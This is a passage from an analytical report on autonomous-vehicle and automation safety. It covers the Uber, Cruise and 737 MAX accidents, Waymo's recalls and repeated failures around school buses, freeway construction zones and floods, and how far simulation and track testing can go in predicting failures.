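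It is harder to say who at Cruise could have known. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford's law school, objected that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. The redactions cover much of the reasoning behind the pull-over rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cruise's engineers had considered a person under the car. The engineers could have foreseen this case without knowing anything about raised legs or lidar. A car that hits a pedestrian may well end up on top of them, and an analyst using STPA would ask when a command to move after a collision becomes unsafe.

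What Cruise knew after the crash is much clearer. At 3:45 the next morning, a director told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed regulators that day. According to the Quinn Emanuel review, the executives meant to play a full video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and nobody told the officials about the dragging. The lawyers blamed this on poor leadership and a preoccupation with press reports that had wrongly held the Cruise car responsible for the first impact.

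The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone, but it did not interview the regulators. Its finding now seems too lenient, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, to filing a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise recalled its cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

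### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The automation involved in the 737 MAX accidents, Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed rules that engineers had written and had no learned component. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The accidents still matter here because MCAS acted without a command from the pilots, Boeing relied on people to catch its errors, and the aircraft had passed aviation's demanding certification process.

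Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. One of its two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS used only that sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control. The aircraft hit the sea less than 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators also found errors in maintenance and in the crew's handling of the emergency. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. A sensor again gave a false reading, MCAS again pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

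Aviation's rule that no single failure may prevent safe flight and landing should have ruled out MCAS's reliance on one sensor. But Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false MCAS command and correct it within a few seconds, so it rated such a command as less than catastrophic, which made a single sensor acceptable. If pilots took longer, a sensor fault could destroy the aircraft.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) found that the crews had not responded as Boeing's hazard assessment expected. A bad angle-of-attack reading triggers MCAS and also sets off other warnings, so the pilots had to find the cause of the nose-down movement while dealing with several alarms. Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, said in the Daily Herald that nobody had evaluated this scenario in the simulator. The NTSB also noted that FAA guidance allowed manufacturers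 to make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alarms at once.

Some people at Boeing had reason to doubt the design. The 2020 final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS command and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's documents recorded that reaction time and gave about four seconds as typical. In 2015 a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

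The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. They had the technical knowledge, but they worked for the company whose assumptions they were checking. The committee found that some of them knew about the ten-second result and that Boeing had not passed it to the FAA. Delegation let the assumption stand because these employees did not report the result to the FAA either.

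Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high, and cannot overpower the pilots. Pilots now train for the failure in a simulator. Congress also passed a law that tightened supervision of delegated employees and required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about critical systems.

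### What could anyone have found beforehand?

The causes of these accidents differ in how easily someone could have discovered them:

| | Uber | Cruise | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| No available method would reliably have found it | The exact sequence of wrong labels for this woman | The exact posture that left one leg in view of the lidar | None |
| An ordinary hazard analysis would have found it | The loss of past positions at each change of label | Pulling over with a person under the car | A false sensor reading that triggers MCAS and several alarms together |
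| People in the company knew and did not act on it | Jaywalkers; supervisors on their phones; no hard braking during the delay | The dragging, which staff knew about by morning and did not explain to regulators | The slow reaction in the simulator; the question about one sensor |

Cruise's entry in the last row is a failure to report the accident, not a cause of it. The other entries involve some judgement. For example, an analyst might have listed the loss of an object's earlier positions as a possible software failure without realising that the object's label could change so often in five seconds.

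The specific triggers in the top row were dangerous only because of the rules around them. If Uber's software had kept the woman's past positions, the car could have stopped even though the software kept mislabelling her. Cruise's car could have stayed where it was despite misjudging the side of the impact, if its map had been right. Engineers could have examined these rules without predicting the specific errors.

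### Missing knowledge or neglected knowledge?

The argument that neglect caused these accidents rests on how many protections had to fail together. In Tempe, an attentive supervisor would probably have prevented the death, and the tests suggest that Volvo's emergency braking probably would have too. Neither protection required anyone to know why the software would go wrong. Uber restored the second employee and Volvo's braking within nine months of the crash, without any scientific advance. Boeing's second sensor was already on the aircraft. If this argument is right, better methods of finding failures would have changed little, because the companies were not using the protections they already had.

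People who blame accidents on missing knowledge can answer that hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose a company's engineers have logged 1,000 safety concerns, five of which would lead to a serious accident (these figures are invented). After a crash, an investigator finds the relevant entry, and it looks like an obvious warning. Before the crash, that entry had a one-in-200 chance of being among the five, and a company that stopped work for every such concern would never release anything.

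The earlier safety records were little help either. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of these, and none involved hitting a pedestrian. Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. An engineer can correct the rule about jaywalkers, but nobody can list every other object that the network will mislabel.

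Uber has a weak case for saying its failure was foreseeable only in hindsight, because the relevant concerns stood out at the time. The company met jaywalkers routinely, trained people to deal with them and repeatedly caught supervisors on their phones. Cruise has a better case, since the public evidence doesn't show what its engineers had considered. Boeing falls between the two, because it had a worrying result from one test pilot, but nobody had measured how ordinary crews would react to a false MCAS command with several alarms sounding. Boeing could have found out by giving a few crews a faulty sensor reading in a simulator. Much of what looks unknown in these accidents would have been easy to find out before release if someone had been responsible for asking. Neglect therefore explains more of the three cases than the limits of engineering do.

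The sample is too small and too selective to extend this conclusion to autonomous systems in general. The three accidents were chosen because they were serious and well documented, and both qualities favour evidence of neglect. A serious accident usually requires several protections to fail, so there are more chances that someone knew about one of them. Investigators can also find ignored warnings, such as emails, but nobody writes a warning about a failure they haven't imagined. Even if the three were a random sample of serious accidents, and neglect had been decisive in all of them, up to 63 per cent of such accidents could still have been impossible to foresee, based on the zero-failure formula at 95 per cent confidence.

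## Do software fixes stop a known failure from recurring?

Once a failure has happened on the road, the company can try to fix its cause. When an American manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect, it files a recall report with NHTSA and corrects the defect. This correction, called the recall remedy, is usually a software update for a driverless car, and the company can send it to its whole fleet within about two weeks. Waymo declared three safety defects between December 2025 and June 2026, and in all three cases its cars later failed again in much the same way.

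### School buses

Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 it issued a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release sometimes caused cars that had stopped for a school bus to classify themselves as blocking it and move off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

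In the first event that Waymo later traced to this fault, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past the stop arm. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front, close to children getting off. A media report of the Atlanta event led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that Waymo's cars had probably done this before, because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

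Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and by 17 November every affected car had it. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for another vehicle over waiting for a loading school bus. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which put the correction on record but made no further change to the cars.

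Austin's school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. Waymo wrote to the school district on 5 November that software updates were in place. On 20 November, the district's lawyers replied in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that they had counted 19 violations since the school year began, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

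Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the district knew of 20 by 5 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports 24 by mid-January. Allowing for holidays, the last five came in roughly five weeks of school, or one a week instead of 1.5. Even if the fix had done nothing, a count of five or fewer would occur about a quarter of the time.

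The best-documented of these violations happened on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children on the far side of an undivided road. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, and a fifth followed the Waymo.

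The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the Board has not yet determined a cause. But the car had stopped and requested help, so the rule about blocking other vehicles may not have contributed. A person gave the mistaken answer, and the remedy, as described in the recall report, does not address the people who give such answers. The November update could have worked as intended and still not have prevented this violation.

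The software may also have had other faults. The recall report explains only why a car that was stopped or stopping would move off again, but Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that many of the cars in the videos did not visibly stop or even slow down. In Atlanta, the school district had reported six violations since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If any of the six happened before the August release, that release cannot explain them all.

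### What does "a majority" after the remedy mean?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

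NHTSA's statement shows that the violations continued, but not whether they became more or less frequent. About nine weeks passed between the wide deployment of the faulty release and the completion of the update. If NHTSA's count runs to early November 2026, it includes about 35 weeks of school after the update. If the weekly rate had not changed, about 80 per cent of the incidents would have happened after the update. If only a bare majority of 51 per cent did, the weekly rate would have dropped by nearly three-quarters.

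If the count stopped in mid-January 2026, however, it covers only about six weeks of school after the update, and a majority of incidents in those weeks would mean that the weekly rate had risen by at least half. The count's dates and total would show whether the rate rose. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), written from the agency's filing, found only the phrase "a large number of reported incidents" and no total.

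Waymo's reply has a similar gap. A citation requires a camera or a police officer, and the 22 September event, the first on Waymo's list, did not lead to a citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It already knew that its cars had difficulty with construction zones. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation that covered reports of Waymo cars entering them, and it closed the investigation in July 2025, citing the company's recalls (Asianet Newsable, *US regulator closes probe into Waymo vehicles*, 2025).

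The freeway failures began in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up as it passed the construction signs, and that police chased it.

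Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It changed the software to recognise construction zones better, to rank them above other hazards and to slow down when the car may already be inside one. It also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and finished by 29 June. According to the recall report, freeway service began to resume on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July, which would fit a gradual restart.

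On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Footage described in Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department pointed out that the cars had entered construction zones again after Waymo's corrections.

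Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets the same day but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. California will lift the order when Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. The order and the wider halt were both still in force on 23 November, according to *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

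The June update may have made such incursions rarer. Public reports list 13 cars that entered freeway construction zones before the update and three that did so after it. Counting dates is safer than counting cars, because the cars share software and several made the same mistake on the same day. Incursions happened on three dates in about 27 weeks of freeway service before the May halt, and on one date in the 19 weeks after the return. If the update had changed nothing, the chance of one date or none in those 19 weeks would still be more than a third. This calculation assumes that the public list is complete and that the cars met roadworks equally often in both periods, and nobody outside the company can check either assumption.

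### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it into a creek. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and treats these restrictions as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a final one.

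A month later, on 20 May, a Waymo in Atlanta drove a journalist through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). On 18 November, heavy rain left Waymos stuck at flooded places in San Francisco, and the company suspended its Bay Area service. It suspended service there again on 23 November, before the storms arrived. Blocking a flooded junction is less dangerous than driving into deep water at speed, so the San Francisco cases may show a safer failure rather than a recurrence of the old one.

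Waymo's 2025 and 2026 recalls also covered an older problem with barriers, which *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones* summarises.

| Failure | Recall and remedy | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting stationary roadway barriers | 1,212 cars, May 2025 | Unclear; NHTSA closed its case in July 2025 |
| Passing stopped school buses | Update in November 2025; recall of 3,067 vehicles in December | Yes, in Austin by January 2026 |
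| Driving into floodwater | Limits on times and places from April 2026; recall of 3,791 vehicles in May | Yes, in Atlanta in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | Update and recall of 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 | Yes, near Burlingame in November |

### Why a fix can fail

Engineers correct the causes they have found, but a hazard usually has several, and any one that remains can still produce it. After the Phoenix events, Waymo improved how its cars handled freeway closures, but a month later cars in California entered construction lanes by driving between cones. The interim flood remedy applied to faster roads, so it might not have covered a slow city street in Atlanta. A car can pass a school bus because its software treats the bus as an obstruction, or because a remote agent gives the wrong answer.

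A fix can also fail because the car's rules compete. Planning software often gives each bad outcome a penalty, multiplies the penalty by the estimated probability of the outcome, and chooses the action with the lowest total. Waymo has not published how its software weighs such choices, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that blocking a priority vehicle costs 10 points and passing a loading school bus costs 100. The car sees a 5 per cent chance that the bus is still loading and a 10 per cent chance that it is blocking the bus:

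cost of driving on = 100 × 0.05 = 5
cost of waiting = 10 × 0.10 = 1

The car waits. A new release then changes the prediction method, and the estimated chance of blocking the bus rises from 10 to 95 per cent. Waiting now carries a penalty of 9.5 points, so the car drives on, even though the penalty for passing a school bus has not changed. This is close to what Waymo says happened after August 2025.

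Engineers could raise the penalty for passing a loading bus to 1,000. The expected penalty for driving on would then be 50 points, and the car would wait. But if the vision software wrongly put the chance that the bus is loading at 0.1 per cent, the expected penalty would be only 1 point, and the car would still go. The car would also wait behind an empty, parked bus if the software put the chance that it is loading at 2 per cent, because the expected penalty for driving on would be 20 points. An absolute rule to stay put removes the need to weigh penalties, but it works only when the car or its remote assistant recognises that the bus is loading.

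The August release also shows how an update can break something that used to work. Engineers guard against this with regression tests, but a test that ended when the car stopped for the bus would have passed the faulty software, because the error came after the stop. Later releases can bring back a corrected fault in the same way. The cars had probably received many updates between the remedy and November 2026, so NHTSA has to find out which software was running in each incident as well as whether the original correction worked.

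### How many clean encounters would be enough?

Suppose Waymo wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. The zero-failure formula gives the number of encounters it needs without a violation:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

If one violation occurs, the number of encounters needed rises from 30,000 to about 47,000. Waymo has said that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). Assuming 3,000 a week, collecting 30,000 would take ten weeks of school. Waymo began installing its correction six days after deciding to release it. Even if every car had been running the new software during those six days, the fleet would have had fewer than 3,000 encounters at that rate. According to the recall report, the correction passed validation, but the report includes no test results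 or target rate.

With the same assumed figure, the absence of citations since March can be turned into a limit on the violation rate. About 20 weeks of school would contain 60,000 encounters. If the authorities had recorded every violation, a clean record would put the rate below one in 20,000. But many buses have no cameras. If only a fraction q of violations leads to a citation, each encounter produces one with probability p × q, and the formula becomes

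p < 3 ÷ (n × q)

If one violation in ten leads to a citation, the limit weakens tenfold, to one in 2,000. Waymo could avoid this problem by counting violations in its own driving logs.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. No such figure has become public. After the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA asked a similar question about school zones, but the published text of Waymo's reply contained no number.

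Without the count, outsiders cannot test the claim by Waymo's chief safety officer, in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), that the November update made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Austin has issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles that passed its school buses, nearly all of them driven by people. Koopman compares a rate of 12 per cent for Waymo, based on 24 violations by a fleet of about 200, with around 1 per cent for the city's human drivers. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's estimates of two million miles a week and 2,000 vehicles imply about 1,000 miles a week per car, roughly four times the American average. Adjusting for distance reduces Koopman's ratio from about 12 to about 3. The adjusted ratio could still be too high or too low, since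 the two groups may drive at different times and pass different numbers of buses.

Koopman also quotes an Austin school police official who said that about 98 per cent of people who received a violation did not receive another that semester. This suggests that tickets work on human drivers. But the number of encounters with school buses is missing for these drivers, as it is for the autonomous vehicles, and a person who rarely meets a school bus has few chances to offend again.

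### Was the public the test?

Waymo's defenders can point out that it found the school-bus fault within weeks, updated every affected car within 18 days of deciding to do so and declared the defect itself. Waymo reported no collisions from that fault, and nobody was hurt in the construction-zone events that led to California's order. The fleet's low injury rate also counts in its favour. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks autonomous vehicles remain safer than human drivers. In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), he treats the California order as a chance to improve the technology.

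Critics answer that Waymo tested its corrections on people who had not agreed to take part. Children who got off a school bus in Austin depended on an update that the company had validated in a few days, and the district's cameras supplied much of the evidence that the update was inadequate. The lack of injuries is weak evidence of how dangerous the violations were, because Austin and Atlanta together documented only about 30. With no injuries in 30 violations, the zero-failure formula rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only an injury risk above about 10 per cent per violation. If the true risk were one in 1,000, there would be a 97 per cent chance of seeing no injuries.

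The criticism is stronger for school buses than for floods or freeways. Waymo narrowed its operating domain on the day of the San Antonio flood and the day after the Bay Area incursions, which removed much of the risk while its engineers worked. Austin's school district asked for a similar restriction, with no driverless cars from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning or from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo would have lost a little over eight hours of service each school day. According to the district's police chief, whom Koopman quotes, the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined.

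## What can simulation and track tests show before release?

Waymo began installing its school-bus correction six days after deciding to release it, too soon for the company to try the new software on thousands of real buses. In that time a developer can simulate thousands of encounters, or park a bus on a closed track and drive up to it repeatedly. Engineers can then choose the dangerous situation and repeat it without putting a child in the road. The main kinds of test differ in what they hold fixed:

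| Test | What stays fixed | What engineers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop replay | The recorded sensor data and everyone's movements | The software |
| Closed-loop replay | The opening scene and, in simple versions, the paths of other road users | The software, and with it the car's movements and what it sees next |
| Scenario from a catalogue | The type of situation, such as a child crossing from behind a van | Speeds, distances, timing, light and weather |
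| Track test | The site, the dummies and the script | The software and a few conditions, such as speed |

In an open-loop replay, engineers run new software on a recording of a past drive and check its decisions. If the recorded car waited behind a bus picking up passengers and the new software outputs a command to move off, they have found a fault. But the recording can't show what would have happened next, because it was filmed from a car that stayed still.

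A closed-loop simulator moves the virtual car as the driving software commands and produces new sensor data from each new position. Older simulators do this with computer graphics and physics. Some newer ones use a world model, a neural network trained on recordings to generate the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's movements. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes one that generates seven camera views at once and can add a horse to a city street.

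Open-loop and closed-loop replay can give opposite results. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, further trained publicly available planning software for a new vehicle. Its open-loop score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but in closed-loop tests its success rate fell from 82.2 to 78.1 per cent and its collision rate rose from 4.4 to 12.2 per cent. The open-loop score was based on the whole planned path, but a car follows only the first part of each plan before making a new one. A small speed error at the start hardly affected the score, but the car repeated it with every new plan.

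Other road users are difficult to simulate too. If the simulation replays their recorded paths, a virtual car that brakes earlier than the original may be hit from behind by a driver who would have slowed down in reality. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) states that such simulations show what could have happened, not exactly what would have.

Track tests use a real car with real brakes and sensors, but the number of runs is small. By the zero-failure formula, 60 clean runs past a parked bus only put the failure rate below about 5 per cent, and only for that bus on that track. Track tests can also check a simulator. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that Waymo uses a closed course to confirm that its simulations accurately represent the car's performance, and that neither simulation nor driving alone is enough to decide whether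 the software is ready.

### Making rare events common

Simulating ordinary traffic wastes most of the computing time, because nothing dangerous happens in most runs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a child runs out once in every 10,000 times a car passes a parked van, and that the car hits 2 per cent of these children. The collision rate is then 2 per million passes, so engineers would have to simulate about 50 million passes to see 100 collisions.

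Rare-event simulation needs far fewer runs:

1. Engineers change the simulator so that a child runs out in half of all passes.
2. They simulate 10,000 passes. About 5,000 include a child, and the car hits about 100 of them.
3. They give each collision a weight, which is the true frequency of its situation divided by the frequency in the simulator: 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002.
4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of passes: 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000002, or 2 per million.

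In general, if situation x has frequency f(x) on the road and g(x) in the simulator, the estimated collision rate from N runs is

(1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ), summed over the runs that end in a collision.

With 100 collisions, the error due to chance is about 10 per cent. But the frequency of 0.0001 is an assumption that the simulated passes don't test. If children near a school run out five times as often, the true rate there is 10 per million, but the simulator would still produce the same 100 collisions.

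The collision rate also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the car stops for every child who appears early and hits 20 per cent of those who appear late. The 2 per cent figure is then correct only if a tenth of the children appear late. If three-tenths do, the rate rises to 6 per cent. Running the simulator for longer would reduce random error but would not correct a wrong mix.

The weights can also make the estimate unstable. If the car hit something in just one of the 5,000 passes without a child, that collision would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate from 2 per million to about 200. Weighting can't account for situations the simulator never produces.

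*TeraSim* (2025) used this kind of simulation to estimate a crash rate for the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system. Over about 6,000 episodes, the estimate was 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the paper's figure for human drivers. The paper treats this result as validation of the simulator. The result is better evidence that the simulator can produce crashes than that the rate is right, because checking the rate would require crash data from Autoware cars on real roads. The simulation also gave the software the true positions of surrounding objects, so the estimate leaves out perception errors.

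### Do simulated outcomes match real ones?

Even with the right frequencies, the estimate is wrong if the car would hit a simulated child but miss a real one, or the reverse. Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, show how carefully a developer can set up such a test. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with 107 fatal crashes and could use 72. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the work was for Waymo, calculated how the vehicles had moved.

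The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, creating 91 test cases. They started the virtual car well before the conflict and timed its approach so that it would collide unless it reacted. The other road user took no evasive action, which usually made the test harder. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

The software failed to avoid the crash in 7 of the 91 cases, and in all seven it had to respond to another road user. Four of these crashes became less severe. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11 to 0.7 per cent. In the other three of the seven, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, as it had hit the original car.

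Waymo's later record on the road shows a similar pattern to these results, with a much larger reduction in injury crashes at intersections than in rear-end ones. This is only a loose check, because the simulations included just three cases of the Waymo being hit from behind. The study also could not reveal occasional lapses in perception, because the simulated sensors performed at their average level and the scenes mostly left out other traffic.

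Waymo has also simulated these crashes with a model of an attentive human driver. The model copies the Waymo's behaviour until the conflict begins, so the comparison covers only emergency reactions, as it did for the child in Santa Monica.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulated and real outcomes by driving a small car around obstacles on indoor tracks and repeating the tests in a simulated copy. One driving system was a single network that steered from camera images. The other was modular, with separate software for detecting obstacles by lidar, planning a path and controlling the car. In a third version of the tests, called mixed reality, the real car drove while a computer inserted virtual objects into its sensor data.

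| Test | Failures with the real car | In simulation | In mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy course, both systems | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harder course, single network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder course, modular system | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, single network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular system | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

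The single network failed in simulation on a course that it could drive in reality, and succeeded in simulation in a room where the real car failed every time. To find out why the modular system failed, the researchers gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the failures had come from perception. They had not appeared in simulation because the simulated lidar data was too clean.

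The numbers are small enough that, if the modular system failed equally often in both settings, chance would produce a split as uneven as four failures against none about 8 per cent of the time. Results from a toy-sized car also cannot establish how large the gap is in a robotaxi company's simulator. But the experiment shows that a simulator can be wrong in both directions for the same software, so a developer cannot correct for the gap by adding a fixed safety margin.

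The same problem occurs outside road transport. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris. The arm seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, but tests on physical hardware revealed its limits.

World models may narrow the perception gap because they learn from real images. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports that results in its simulator correlated with real-vehicle tests across six versions of the driving software, with coefficients of 0.88 and 0.84. These are the developer's own figures, and with only six versions, a measured correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true one between about 0.24 and 0.99. Ranking versions is also easier than estimating how often they fail, because a simulator that showed only a tenth of each version's real failures could still rank them correctly.

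Published research rarely traces a simulator error through to its effect on safety. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulation and real driving. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic its images are cannot show that more realistic images make test results more accurate.

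### When has a developer tested enough scenarios?

Even with a perfect simulator, developers would have to decide when to stop adding scenarios. If they describe a scene by ten features, such as weather and traffic speed, and allow five values for each, there are nearly 10 million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair of values, but a failure may occur only when three conditions are present at once. For example, a Cruise car dragged a woman after a collision in which the lidar could track only her raised leg, at a spot where the map mislabelled the edge of the lane.

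Another way to define coverage is to weight each class of situation by how often cars meet it. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, estimate the chance of failure in a class as 1/(2 + t) after t clean tests. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of all situations, the overall chance of failure, leaving severity aside, is

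Σ pᵢ/(2 + tᵢ)

Suppose cyclists appear in 1 per cent of situations in one city, and the developer runs 10,000 tests in the same proportion, 100 of them with cyclists, without a failure. The estimated failure rate is 0.99/9,902 + 0.01/102, or about one in 5,000 situations. In a second city, where cyclists appear in 20 per cent of situations, the same test results give 0.8/9,902 + 0.2/102, or about one in 490. The estimated risk is about ten times as high for the same software.

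The developer could have prepared better by giving cyclists a larger share of the tests than their share of the road users that cars meet. For a fixed number of tests, the sum is smallest when 2 + tᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ, so even in the first city cyclists should get about 9 per cent of the tests instead of 1 per cent. Haensel and colleagues propose that the whole fleet report how often it meets each class, so the developer can update the estimate and add tests when cars move to a new city.

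This method works only for classes that somebody has defined, and developers take many of those from past events. Records of human crashes include many drivers who ran red lights, but no car that pulled over with a person underneath because its software had misjudged the impact. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a program that generates new variations on old crashes, and evaluates it partly by how closely its reaction times, braking and crash types resemble real ones. This resemblance makes the scenarios believable, but it also keeps them close to the ways people already crash.

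According to Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo considers adding any collision it observes to its catalogue of several thousand scenarios. This helps prevent a repeat, but a failure that only a machine would make may have to happen once before it enters the catalogue.

### The case for repetition

Developers reply that no other method lets them repeat dangerous cases after every update. *ZYT-World* (2026), which presents another world model, notes that road testing is expensive and rarely includes safety-critical events. In simulation, engineers can test the old and new software with the same child appearing at the same moment. At the rate assumed earlier, Waymo would need about ten weeks of school to collect 30,000 real encounters with school buses. If each encounter lasts 30 seconds, 100 simulators running at normal speed could produce that many in two and a half hours.

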